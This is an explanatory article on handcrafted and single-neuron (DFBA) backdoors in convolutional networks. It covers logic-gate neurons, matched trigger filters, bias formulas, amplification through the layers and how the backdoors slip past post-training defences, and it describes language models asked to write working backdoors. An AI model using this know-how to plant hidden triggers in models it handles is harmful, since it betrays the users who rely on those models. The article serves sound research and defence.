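# Handcrafted and Single-Neuron Backdoors in Convolutional Networks, and How Far They Are Undetectable

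## What is a handcrafted backdoor?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier return a label chosen by an attacker whenever the picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the classifier behaves normally. Most backdoor research concerns attackers who tamper with the pictures a model learns from. To make a handcrafted backdoor, an attacker instead takes a trained model and changes some of the numbers stored inside it, using calculation rather than further training.

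Two published attacks do this to convolutional networks, a type of network widely used for images. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) turns a chain of existing units into a path from the trigger to the attacker's label. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gets the same effect by editing a single unit in each layer, in an attack called DFBA. Both groups report that their backdoors survived the defences they tried, and Cao and colleagues also offer proofs. The strength of those results depends on what the edited numbers do inside a network.

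### The parts of a small classifier

One network that Cao and colleagues attacked is small enough to use as the example. It sorts images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, into ten classes, 0 to 9. Each image is 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale, so the network receives 784 numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number of its own, a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the bias. The sum passes through an activation function, which in this network is ReLU: it leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In symbols, a neuron's output (its activation) is

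ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A neuron with two inputs, both weighted 1, and a bias of −1.5 outputs 0.5 if both inputs are 1. If only one of them is 1, the sum is −0.5 and the output is zero. The bias sets a threshold below which the neuron outputs nothing, so this neuron computes a logical "and". Hong and colleagues show that single neurons can also compute "or" and "not", and an attacker can in principle combine these operations into any rule, including "if the trigger is there, answer 0".

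The first layer of the example network is convolutional and has sixteen filters. Each filter is a 5 × 5 grid of weights with one bias. The network places the grid over a corner of the image, computes the weighted sum, applies ReLU, then moves the grid by one pixel and repeats until it has covered all 24 × 24 positions. The resulting 576 outputs form a channel. Technically, each output belongs to a separate neuron, but these neurons all share the filter's weights, so editing one edits them all, as Cao and colleagues point out. "Editing one neuron" in a convolutional layer therefore means editing one filter. A filter's output is largest where bright pixels fall under its positive weights and dark pixels under its negative ones, which lets it detect an edge or a stroke.

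A second convolutional layer applies 32 filters to all sixteen channels at once, and a pooling step then shrinks each resulting channel by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The first has 1,024 neurons and the last has ten, one per digit. The last layer's ten sums are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities without changing their order, so the digit with the largest logit is the network's answer. An attacker who wants the answer 0 has to make the logit for 0 larger than the other nine.

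The whole network has about 3.3 million weights and biases, which is tiny by the standards of current models. A training algorithm sets them by going through thousands of labelled images and shifting each number slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. Nobody chooses the individual values, so there is no specification to check them against afterwards.

### Triggers, and how researchers score an attack

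Both attacks build a triggered input with the same formula:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

Here x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern and m is a mask the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the pattern goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. *HAMLOCK* (2025), an attack that changes both the model and the hardware, uses the same formula. On small images both groups mostly used a 4 × 4 patch in the lower right corner, which in MNIST covers 16 of the 784 pixels. Because the patch replaces those 16 pixels instead of blending with them, they have the same values in every triggered image, whatever the digit.

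The label that the attacker wants is the target class. Both groups set it to class 0 in their main experiments.

Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. In the example network, DFBA moved clean accuracy from 99.03% to 99.01% and reached an attack success rate of 100%. (Cao and colleagues keep the term "clean accuracy" for the original model and write "backdoored accuracy" for the same measure on the edited one.)

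Papers measure attack success rate in different ways, which matters when the rate is low but not when it is near 100%. Hong and colleagues count every test image with the trigger, including images that already belong to the target class. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, count only images from other classes. With ten equally common classes, an accurate network with no backdoor scores about 10% on the broader measure and close to zero on the narrower one. If a defence lowers the broader rate to 10%, the backdoor is therefore probably gone, rather than still working one time in ten.

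### Poisoned data and edited weights

Research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They considered a user who sends a network's design to a contractor and accepts the trained weights that come back if they reach an agreed accuracy on images the user has kept private. The contractor poisons the training set by adding images that contain a trigger and are wrongly labelled as a target class. The network can only fit these images by learning to associate the trigger with that class. In one experiment, the backdoored network mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker, but its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, so it would have passed the user's test.

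Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data to find weights that would fit a trigger detector into the existing network. The obvious design for a backdoor is a second, separate network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output, but a user who specified the architecture would notice it. Their threat model also allowed a contractor to set the weights by hand, but they did not pursue this option, and according to Hong and colleagues, later work also used poisoning.

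Hong and colleagues argue that this was a consequence of poisoning, which is only one way for an attacker to get the weights they want into a model. With poisoning, the training algorithm determines which neurons carry the backdoor and what side effects it has. An attacker who edits the weights directly can choose the neurons, control how much each weight changes, and test the result against a known defence and adjust it before handing the model over. Direct editing also takes less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their attack reached a 100% success rate with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well.

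Besides the training data and the weights, a backdoor can be placed in the architecture itself, as the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), for example, inserts one extra neuron just after the first convolutional layer, with seven lines of code. DFBA instead overwrites neurons that the network already has. An added neuron leaves a trace in the code that defines the network, whereas a pure weight edit leaves the code, the layers and the number of parameters unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran a survey, 44.6% of the machine learning researchers and 21.8% of the practitioners said they would read the source code of a third-party model, but doing so would not reveal an edit to the weights.

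The two kinds also differ in how they can be removed. Retraining a network from scratch removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights, but not an architectural backdoor, which is built into the network's structure. However, a user who is able to train from scratch has little need for someone else's model.

### Who could make the edit

Hong and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker. The first is a training contractor, such as a cloud service, that edits the model after training it or after having an honest third party train it. The second downloads a public model, edits it and reposts it on a hosting site, where other people take it for an ordinary copy. The third is an insider at a company that uses the model, who has permission to change the stored file.

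Cao and colleagues focus most on re-hosting, and their example is Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. The two attacks' requirements also differ most in this scenario. Both assume that the attacker can read and change every weight, and neither changes the architecture. The handcrafted attack of Hong and colleagues also needs sample images, between 50 and 250 in their experiments, from a source similar to the training data. The attacker runs them through the network, with and without the trigger, to choose which neurons to use. DFBA needs no images. This difference matters little for a digit reader, since pictures of digits are easy to get, but if a model was trained on private data, such as a company's own collection of faces, even a few dozen similar images may be hard to get.

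Making a handcrafted backdoor may also take less expertise than it did when these attacks first appeared. Wang and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models the weights of trained classifiers and a written description of the backdoor they wanted. The language models had no task data and could not run the classifiers while editing them. All five produced a working backdoor in a small MNIST network without convolutional layers, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, needed to change only six numbers. On ResNet-18, a much larger convolutional network, four of the five succeeded, but clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53% in the best case and to 69.47% in the worst. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so they cannot tell how often such a request works. They also did not try any defence on the edited models, so it is unknown how well these backdoors would stay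 hidden.

### When a defence can act

Defences against backdoors act at different stages. Some filter suspicious images out of the data before training. Others work during training and limit how much any small group of images can influence the model. Post-training defences inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor or try to repair it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on clean images) or pruning (removing neurons that seem to serve no purpose). Test-time defences leave the model unchanged and examine the images it receives in use.

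The first two groups are irrelevant to an edit made after training, because the data and the training procedure contain nothing malicious for a filter or safeguard to detect. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, likewise notes that weight tampering in general bypasses data cleaning because the delivered model is itself the means of attack. A company could vet every image and train the network on its own machines, and an insider could still change the file the following week.

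That leaves post-training and test-time defences. A post-training defence can examine the edited weights but usually doesn't have the trigger, so it must search for the trigger or work without it. A test-time defence can only succeed when the model receives a triggered picture, and by then the model is already in use. Both research groups concentrated on post-training defences. Cao and colleagues tested six of them and concede that a test-time defence could detect their attack.

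Both attacks did well in most of these tests, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough to call them "undetectable". Cao and colleagues describe their backdoor as "provably undetectable" by several leading defences, under assumptions they consider mild. Hong and colleagues claim less. They expect that no defence will ever stop all backdoors, but they also think that for any single backdoored network, some defence exists that would detect it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, who propose a rival attack in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), credit both earlier attacks only with "empirical undetectability against selected defence strategies". Cryptographers use "undetectable" in a much stronger sense, to mean that no efficient procedure, including those not yet invented, can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

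## How is a path built from the trigger to the target class?

The handcrafted attack of Hong and colleagues builds on single neurons that act as logic gates. An attacker could write such gates directly into an untrained network. A trained network is harder to edit because many of its neurons are already in use and the signals between them take many different values, whereas a logic gate takes only 0 or 1. Most of the attack consists of ways to get gate-like behaviour despite these obstacles.

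### Neurons as logic gates

Hong and colleagues give an example of a miniature backdoor with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It raises the logit of one class only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The inputs can be thought of as two pixels, with x₁ black and x₂ white in the trigger.

The first neuron computes "not x₁". With a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, it outputs ReLU(1 − x₁), which is 1 if x₁ is 0 and 0 if x₁ is 1. The second neuron computes "and" as before, with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. Its inputs are the first neuron's output, h, and x₂. A last weight, here 20, connects the second neuron to the logit. There are only four possible inputs:

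| x₁ | x₂ | h = ReLU(1 − x₁) | h + x₂ − 1.5 | Output after ReLU | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the input (0, 1) changes the logit. The other three inputs add exactly zero because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a backdoor can in principle leave the network's answers on ordinary inputs unchanged.

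For a neuron with two positive weights, w₁ and w₂, the bias determines which gate it computes. For "and", both inputs together must activate the neuron but neither can alone, so the bias has to lie between −(w₁ + w₂) and −max(w₁, w₂). For "or", either input must be enough, so the bias has to lie between −min(w₁, w₂) and 0. The formulas in Hong and colleagues' appendix add or subtract a small number ε, and the sign appears to be wrong in both. With weights of 1 and ε = 0.1, their bias for "and" is −0.9, which gives "or" because one active input is enough. Their bias for "or" is −1.1, which gives "and" because both inputs are needed. This apparent error should not affect their experiments, where the biases come from measured activations.

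A single neuron could also compute the whole rule. With weights of −1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, it outputs 0.5 for (0, 1) and zero for the other three inputs. The negative weight implements the "not". The same method extends to a patch of many pixels, with positive weights for the white pixels and negative weights for the black ones.

### Finding neurons that matter little

An attacker who overwrites a neuron in a trained network destroys whatever that neuron did before. Hong and colleagues therefore begin with an ablation analysis. For each neuron in turn, they set its activation to zero, measure the network's accuracy on about 100 images, and restore the neuron. Neurons whose removal does not lower accuracy on these images become candidates for the backdoor path.

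Some neurons in a trained network respond to features that matter for the task, such as the wheels of a car. Others, according to Hong and colleagues, correlate with seemingly arbitrary patterns in the input and have little effect on the later layers. The attack makes some neurons of this second kind respond to the trigger and connects them to the output.

The ablation test is fairly coarse. If removing a neuron turns none of 100 correct answers into a wrong one, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The test also removes neurons one at a time, so two neurons that do the same work will both seem dispensable, although the network needs one of them. A handcrafted backdoor should therefore reduce accuracy slightly, and in most of the experiments it did.

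### Separating triggered inputs from clean ones

The attacker next looks for candidate neurons that already react to the trigger, even if only weakly. Hong and colleagues record each neuron's activations on their sample images with and without the trigger. They approximate the two resulting distributions with normal curves and compute the area that the curves share. The activation separation is one minus this area, so it is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

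In each layer, Hong and colleagues keep the 3–10% of neurons with the largest separation, which is one to three of the 32 neurons in the hidden layer of their MNIST network. Even the best neurons' activations on clean and triggered images still overlap a lot. If the attacker connected these neurons directly to the target class, many clean images would set off the backdoor. Hong and colleagues therefore change the weights until the separation exceeds 0.99.

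That is a demanding threshold. Suppose both curves have the same standard deviation σ and their means are a distance D apart. The curves then cross halfway between the means, and the overlap consists of two equal tails, one from each curve, that extend beyond the crossing point. So

separation = 1 − 2Φ(−D / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. For a separation of 0.99, each tail must contain 0.5% of its distribution. Φ(z) equals 0.005 at z = −2.576, so D must be 2 × 2.576 = 5.15 standard deviations. Distances of one, two, three and four standard deviations only give separations of 0.38, 0.68, 0.87 and 0.95. At 0.99, a threshold halfway between the means would mistake about one clean image in 200 for a triggered one and miss about one triggered image in 200.

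Multiplying all the weights that lead into a neuron by the same positive number c does not make a weak signal easier to separate, because it scales both the distance between the means, D, and the standard deviation, σ, by c, leaving D/σ unchanged. This also holds after ReLU if the attacker scales the bias by c too, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).

Changing the balance between a neuron's inputs helps. Of the signals it receives from the previous layer, a few come from neurons that are already on the backdoor path and are well separated, while the rest vary with the content of the image and act as noise. Hong and colleagues increase the weights on the signals from the path and, if that is not enough, also reduce the weights on the others.

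In an invented example, a neuron has one input from the path. This input averages 0 on clean images and 2 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The neuron's other inputs together add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, whether or not the trigger is present.

| Change to the weights | Distance between means | Standard deviation | Ratio | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
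| None | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| All weights × 3 | 6 | 6.18 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Path weight × 4 | 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.84 |
| Path weight × 4, other weights ÷ 4 | 8 | 2.06 | 3.88 | 0.95 |
| As above, with a second path input | 16 | 2.87 | 5.57 | 0.99 |

With a single path input, the attacker cannot choose weights that raise the ratio above 4, the input's own ratio. A second, independent path input raises this limit because the distances between the means add up while the random variations partly cancel. This is a good reason to use several neurons per layer where the layer is wide enough.

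Some neurons on the path become less active when the trigger appears. Hong and colleagues flip the sign of the weights from these neurons to the next layer, so that a drop in activation increases the next neuron's activation, which corresponds to the "not" gate. They also keep every edited weight below the largest weight already in its layer, so that it does not stand out. They set a "guard bias" that holds the path neurons near zero on clean images, mainly to protect against fine-tuning.

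The procedure then repeats in the next layer, with the newly separated neurons as the path inputs. In the first layer the inputs are the pixels, and those under the patch carry the signal. How well these pixels distinguish triggered images from clean ones depends on the dataset. The lower right corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so white pixels there clearly indicate the trigger. In SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, that corner is sometimes already white, so Hong and colleagues replaced their white square with a blue one.

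The 0.99 figure is a rough estimate because the outputs of ReLU neurons are not normally distributed; many are exactly zero. The attacker also can't measure the tails directly, since 0.5% of the 50 to 250 available images is about one image at most. The attacker uses the threshold to decide when to stop adjusting the weights, but checking whether the backdoor works requires the test set.

### Raising the target logit

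By the last hidden layer, the attacker has a few neurons that are active on triggered images and mostly inactive on clean ones. Finally, the attacker increases the weights from these neurons to the target class's logit.

Suppose a network is given a handwritten 7 and produces a logit of 12 for class 7 and −3 for class 0, the target class. The path has to add more than 15 to the logit for 0. If two path neurons each output 4 when the trigger is present, a weight of 2 on both adds 16 and brings that logit to 13, just enough to win if the other logits stay the same. One neuron alone would add only 8 and leave the answer at 7. Hong and colleagues choose the weights so that only the combined activation of the path neurons changes the answer, and they describe this step as another "and". If one path neuron activates by accident on a clean image, the network can still give the right label.

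The earlier steps do not depend on the target class. Hong and colleagues note that an attacker can change the target from class 0 to another class by redoing only this last edit.

### Filters that match the trigger

Convolutional networks usually end in fully connected layers, so an attacker could apply the steps above to those layers and leave the convolutional filters unchanged. Hong and colleagues say that this would work, but that changing the filters can increase the separation before the signal reaches those layers. A trained network's filters respond to edges, strokes and textures across the whole picture, and their response to a 4 × 4 patch can be faint by comparison. A filter made for the trigger produces a strong signal from the first layer on.

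The best filter for this purpose is a copy of the trigger. If w stands for the list of the filter's weights and p for the list of pixels beneath them, the weighted sum equals

w · p = |w| |p| cos θ,

where |w| and |p| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors and θ is the angle between them. For weights of a given overall size, the sum is largest when the angle is zero, which means that the weights are proportional to the pixels. Engineers call this a matched filter. Hong and colleagues use the related term auto-correlation, the correlation of a pattern with itself.

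The filter must also respond weakly to everything other than the trigger, which requires negative weights. Hong and colleagues rescale the trigger pattern to the range of the layer's existing weights. This range normally includes negative numbers, so the trigger's dark pixels get negative weights. The next table gives the sums for two simple 4 × 4 filters, before bias and ReLU. The checkerboard filter has a weight of 1 where the trigger is white and −1 where it is black. The plain filter has a weight of 1 everywhere, so it matches a solid white square.

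| Pixels under the filter | Checkerboard filter | Plain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard trigger | 8 | 8 |
| All white | 0 | 16 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 8 |
| Left half white, right half black | 0 | 8 |
| Checkerboard with the colours swapped | −8 | 8 |

Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, the checkerboard filter gives at most 8, and only the exact trigger reaches that sum. The plain filter gives 16 for the white square, but also for any other white area of the same size, such as a bright wall. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that it is much easier to get a large separation with a checkerboard than with a square of a single colour.

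They again use ablation to choose which filters to overwrite, this time setting a filter's whole output channel to zero. Zeroing any one of about 90% of the filters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. In the first layer, they typically replace one to three filters. A filter for colour images has separate grids of weights for red, green and blue, and they overwrite only one grid. They also check that simple pruning would not remove the filters they chose.

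The second convolutional layer receives the first layer's output channels, not the pixels, so a filter that copies the trigger would be of no use there. The attacker needs to know what the trigger looks like after the first layer. With the checkerboard filter and a black background, the sum is 8 where the filter lies exactly on the trigger. If the filter moves one pixel to the left, every white pixel it still covers falls under a negative weight, and ReLU turns the sum of −6 into zero. If it moves one step diagonally, the colours line up again, but the filter covers only part of the trigger, and the sum is 4 or 5, depending on the colour of the trigger's corners. The trigger therefore appears in the channel as a peak with a few weaker spots next to it.

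In a real network, the attacker can measure this pattern directly instead of deriving it. Hong and colleagues run clean and triggered versions of the sample images through the edited first layer, subtract one set of outputs from the other, and average the differences. The two versions of each image are identical outside the patch, so the subtraction removes everything the trigger does not affect. The average difference then serves as the pattern for the second layer's new filters, as the trigger did for the first layer.

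By the same argument as before, weights proportional to this difference push the means of clean and triggered inputs as far apart as weights of that size can. They may not give the largest separation, because that also depends on how much each position varies between images. In practice, the attacker only needs enough separation after the last convolutional layer, where the fully connected part of the procedure begins.

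The convolutional network that Hong and colleagues used for SVHN has two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, a pooling step, a fully connected layer with 256 neurons and ten logits. The path from the trigger begins with one to three filters in the first layer and continues through a number of filters in the second. A strong peak survives pooling, and the path then runs through about 8 to 26 of the 256 neurons to the logit for class 0.

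### Fitting the trigger to the network

For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues leave all the filters unchanged and adapt the trigger to them, rather than adapting the filters to a fixed trigger. They call this a meet-in-the-middle attack, after a cryptographic technique that works on a problem from both ends at once. The attacker changes the trigger at the input end and the fully connected weights at the output end, and the two meet at a layer in between.

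The attacker starts with an ordinary pattern, such as a checkerboard, and places it on the sample images. The quantity to increase is the average absolute difference between clean and triggered activations at the chosen layer. Training algorithms use a method called backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the error. The same method can calculate how each pixel of the trigger affects this difference. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that increases it, and the process repeats. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the mask the wrong way round, which would put the trigger everywhere except on the patch.)

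Hong and colleagues changed the trigger's pixels in 50 steps of 2/255 of the brightness range to make the existing filters react more strongly. A pixel's brightness can therefore change by at most 100/255, or about 39% of the range. A black pixel can become dark grey and a white one light grey, so an optimised checkerboard should still look like a checkerboard. Once the separation at the chosen layer is large enough, the attacker edits the fully connected weights in the usual way.

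With this variant, the attacker can no longer choose the trigger freely, and a trigger optimised for one network may work less well on another, which would make it awkward to use a single sticker against several models. The variant also makes the backdoor similar to an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an unedited network misclassifies it. Hong and colleagues make this connection. Their optimised patch changes the values in a hidden layer, and the edited weights carry the change to the output.

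Some of the attack's success may come from the trigger alone. Eggen and colleagues tested this for their own attack, which also combines a computed trigger with a change to the weights, and found that triggered inputs also misled the clean model, though less reliably. Hong and colleagues do not report how often their optimised triggers fool the original networks, although measuring this would have been a simple control. The trigger's share of the success is probably small, because the trigger is optimised only to cause a large change in a hidden layer, not to produce class 0. Without the edited weights, the errors would probably be spread over several classes.

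### How well the attack worked

Hong and colleagues built thirteen handcrafted models from six combinations of network and dataset. Besides the solid square and the checkerboard, their triggers included a patch of random pixels and a watermark, which is a larger pattern. The ranges in the table cover the different triggers.

| Network and dataset | Triggers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | What the attacker changed |
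|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2 | 97% | 94–95% | 100% | Fully connected weights |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 3 | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% | Fully connected weights |
| Small convolutional, SVHN | 2 | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% | Filters and fully connected weights |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% | Trigger and fully connected weights |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 92% | 92% | 100% | Trigger and fully connected weights |
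| Inception-ResNet, faces | 1 | 98% | 99% | 99% | Trigger and fully connected weights |

The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case. It was lowest for the solid square on the fully connected SVHN network and the random patch on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. On the face network, which distinguishes 65 public figures, the attack worked only with the watermark, because faces rarely reach the corner of a photograph and what appears there has little effect on the network's output.

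The losses in accuracy were small. The largest was three percentage points, in the MNIST network with a checkerboard trigger and in the small convolutional SVHN network with a random patch. On MNIST, this doubled the share of misread digits from 3% to 6%. A user who knew the original accuracy and had a few thousand labelled digits would notice the drop, but the drop alone would not indicate a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the loss was one point or less, and the face network gained a point, or about six or seven of the 650 test images.

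Hong and colleagues also backdoored the same networks by poisoning 5–20% of the training images. Poisoning and handcrafting had about the same success rates. Clean accuracy was somewhat better with poisoning, which scored higher in seven of the thirteen comparisons and lower in two. Hong and colleagues give no error bars and argue that the variety of tasks and networks makes up for this. That variety does support the general claim that the attack works, but a difference of one or two points between individual models could easily be chance.

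Handcrafting needs far fewer images than poisoning, but this comparison slightly overstates its advantage because the attacker starts from a network that someone else has trained on the full dataset. Handcrafting is also quick, taking Hong and colleagues a few minutes on an ordinary laptop for the smaller networks and about an hour for the face network.

The evidence that an attacker can build a path by editing convolutional filters comes mainly from two models, both of them the small SVHN network (see the last column of the table). All six models for CIFAR-10 and faces come from the meet-in-the-middle variant, which does not change the filters, and the other five have no convolutional layers. The SVHN results cover only the checkerboard and the random patch. Hong and colleagues left out the solid square, either because it did not suit this network or because neither poisoning nor handcrafting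 succeeded with it.

For the deeper networks, the edited part of the path may be very short. A standard ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, which produces the logits. If the filters are left unchanged, the edit only increases the weights from a few existing features to the logit for class 0, and the optimised trigger has to activate those features. This is still a working backdoor, but it provides little evidence about whether the matched filters from the SVHN experiment would carry a signal through a dozen or more convolutional layers.

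More recent work suggests that a deep network does not require an optimised trigger. Wang and colleagues chose a plain white 4 × 4 square in advance and had language models edit a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to respond to it. The best edit reached a 100% success rate and changed 83,407 of the network's numbers. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes has only 5,130 weights and biases, so most of the changes must have been in earlier layers, which are almost entirely convolutional. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the edited network detects the square, so it is unclear whether its filters work like those of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin.

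## How can one neuron per layer carry a backdoor?

In DFBA, Cao and colleagues calculate every edit from the network's own weights and the range of values a pixel can take, without the measurements on sample images that the handcrafted attack requires. They use one neuron in each layer except the last and choose it almost at random. The neuron in the first layer only needs a connection to the pixels under the trigger, and each later neuron needs a connection to the one chosen in the layer before.

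The first of these neurons, the switch neuron, is positive when the trigger is present and almost always zero otherwise. The other neurons on the backdoor path only amplify its signal and pass it on.

### The switch neuron

The attacker first sets the switch neuron's weights to zero for all pixels outside the patch and leaves the trained weights for pixels under the patch unchanged. A triggered image can show any digit, and without this step the rest of the image would change the neuron's sum.

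Hong and colleagues usually fix a trigger pattern and shape a filter to match it, whereas Cao and colleagues keep the weights and work out which pattern produces the largest sum. They don't need to search for this pattern, because each pixel adds its weight times its value to the sum, independently of the others. On a greyscale image, the sum is largest when pixels with positive weights are white and all others are black. On a colour image, the same rule applies separately to red, green and blue, so each trigger pixel has one of eight colours, such as black, yellow or cyan.

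The attacker can therefore choose the patch's size and place, but the weights determine its pattern. *HAMLOCK* uses the same rule for its own first-layer neuron and adds a variant that fixes the pattern and changes the signs of the weights to fit it. This variant lets the attacker choose the pattern but lowers accuracy more. On a CIFAR-10 network that started at 92.9%, clean accuracy was 91.2% when the signs were changed and 92.7% when the pattern was calculated from the weights.

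The last step is the bias. If w stands for the weights under the patch and δ for the trigger's pixel values, the attacker sets

b = λ − Σwδ,

where λ is a small positive number, 0.1 by default. Every triggered image then makes the neuron output exactly λ, because the patch is the same in all of them and no other pixel counts. In the handcrafted attack, by contrast, a neuron's activation on triggered images varies from picture to picture.

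For example, a toy neuron with three input pixels and weights 2, −1 and 1.5 has the trigger (1, 0, 1). The trigger's weighted sum is 3.5, so the bias is 0.1 − 3.5 = −3.4.

| Pixels under the patch | Weighted sum | After adding the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (1, 0, 1) | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean patch (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | 2.85 | −0.55 | 0 |
| All white (1, 1, 1) | 2.5 | −0.9 | 0 |
| All black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −3.4 | 0 |

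The first clean patch looks quite similar to the trigger, but the neuron still outputs zero.

### When a clean image leaves the switch off

Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which they call Lemma 1. With the bias above, the neuron's sum for an image with pixel values x is

Σwx + λ − Σwδ = λ − Σw(δ − x).

None of the terms w(δ − x) can be negative. If w is positive, δ is the highest possible value, so δ − x is zero or more. If w is negative, δ is the lowest possible value, so δ − x is zero or less, and multiplying it by the negative weight gives zero or more again. Each term therefore equals its absolute value, and the neuron's output is

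ReLU(λ − Σ|w(x − δ)|).

This is zero whenever Σ|w(x − δ)| ≥ λ. The sum measures how far the patch is from the trigger, with each pixel's difference multiplied by the size of its weight. For the clean patch in the table, the sum is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.65, and 0.1 − 0.65 gives the −0.55 found before.

The condition holds for every possible image, so the attacker does not need samples. Because no term is negative, differences between the patch and the trigger cannot cancel out. If one pixel is too dark, no other pixel can make up for it.

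The same condition limits how far the trigger's pixels can be from their intended values. In the toy example, the neuron outputs zero if the first pixel has a brightness of 0.94 instead of 1, since 2 × 0.06 is more than 0.1. Smaller weights allow more error. With sixteen weights of 0.1, the pixels can be off by an average of 0.06, or about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. Cao and colleagues insert the trigger digitally, so it is always exact. In a physical attack like Gu and colleagues' stop-sign sticker, a camera would change the trigger's brightness and colour. The DFBA experiments do not show whether the switch would still work with such changes.

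### Making the signal strong enough

An output of 0.1 is too weak to change the network's answer, so the attacker amplifies it in each following layer. The attacker sets the chosen neuron's bias and incoming weights to zero, except for the weight from the previous path neuron, which is set to γ, the amplification factor. The neuron then only multiplies the signal by γ. In the last layer, the attacker connects the path to the target class's logit with a weight of γ and to all the other logits with a weight of −γ.

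The small MNIST network has four layers with weights. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 10, the signal develops as follows.

| Stage | Triggered image | Clean image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 | 0 |
| Pooling | 1 | 0 |
| Fully connected layer | 10 | 0 |
| Added to the logit for class 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Added to each of the other nine logits | −100 | 0 |

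The trigger gives class 0 a logit advantage of 200, far more than the typical differences between logits in such a network. The path adds nothing on a clean image, so the network gives the same answer as the pruned classifier, which lacks the path's neurons.

By default, Cao and colleagues choose γ so that λγᴸ⁻¹ = 100, where L is the number of layers. For the four-layer network, this gives γ = 10. A network with one hidden layer needs a γ of 1,000 because it has only one multiplication to get from 0.1 to 100. Deeper networks spread the growth over more layers, so γ is closer to 1, at about 1.6 for 16 layers and 1.07 for 101.

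Editing one neuron per layer can mean changing thousands of weights, because a single neuron can have that many incoming weights. In the MNIST network, the second filter on the path has 400 and the fully connected neuron has 3,200, and the attacker sets all but a few of them to zero. Counting biases and the edits in the first and last layers, the attacker overwrites about 3,600 of the network's 3.3 million parameters, or 0.1%. The many zeros are a possible clue for anyone who inspects the weights.

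The exact zero on clean images depends on ReLU. GELU, a smoother activation function that many newer networks use, turns negative sums into small negative outputs, no lower than about −0.17. Cao and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that this would have little effect on the answers and that GELU would behave much like ReLU on triggered images. Both claims depend on γ. If the toy neuron were the switch in the four-layer network, the clean patch from the table would lower the logit for class 0 by about 1.7 and raise the others by the same amount, which could make the network misread an unclear 0. In a deep network, this side effect would be small, but GELU roughly halves small positive sums, so with a γ of 1.6 the trigger's signal would shrink from layer to layer instead of growing. The default settings would therefore probably fail in a deep GELU network, although other settings might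 work.

### How often clean images turn on the switch

If pixel values were random, accidental activation would be practically impossible. Suppose the patch has sixteen pixels, each weight is 1 or −1, and the pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each trigger pixel is either 0 or 1, so each difference |x − δ| is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The switch turns on only if the sixteen differences add up to less than 0.1.

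With two pixels, the combinations that meet this condition form a small triangle in the corner of a square, with an area of 0.1²/2. With three pixels, they form a pyramid in the corner of a cube, with a volume of 0.1³/6. In general, the probability for n pixels is 0.1ⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For sixteen pixels,

0.1¹⁶/16! ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

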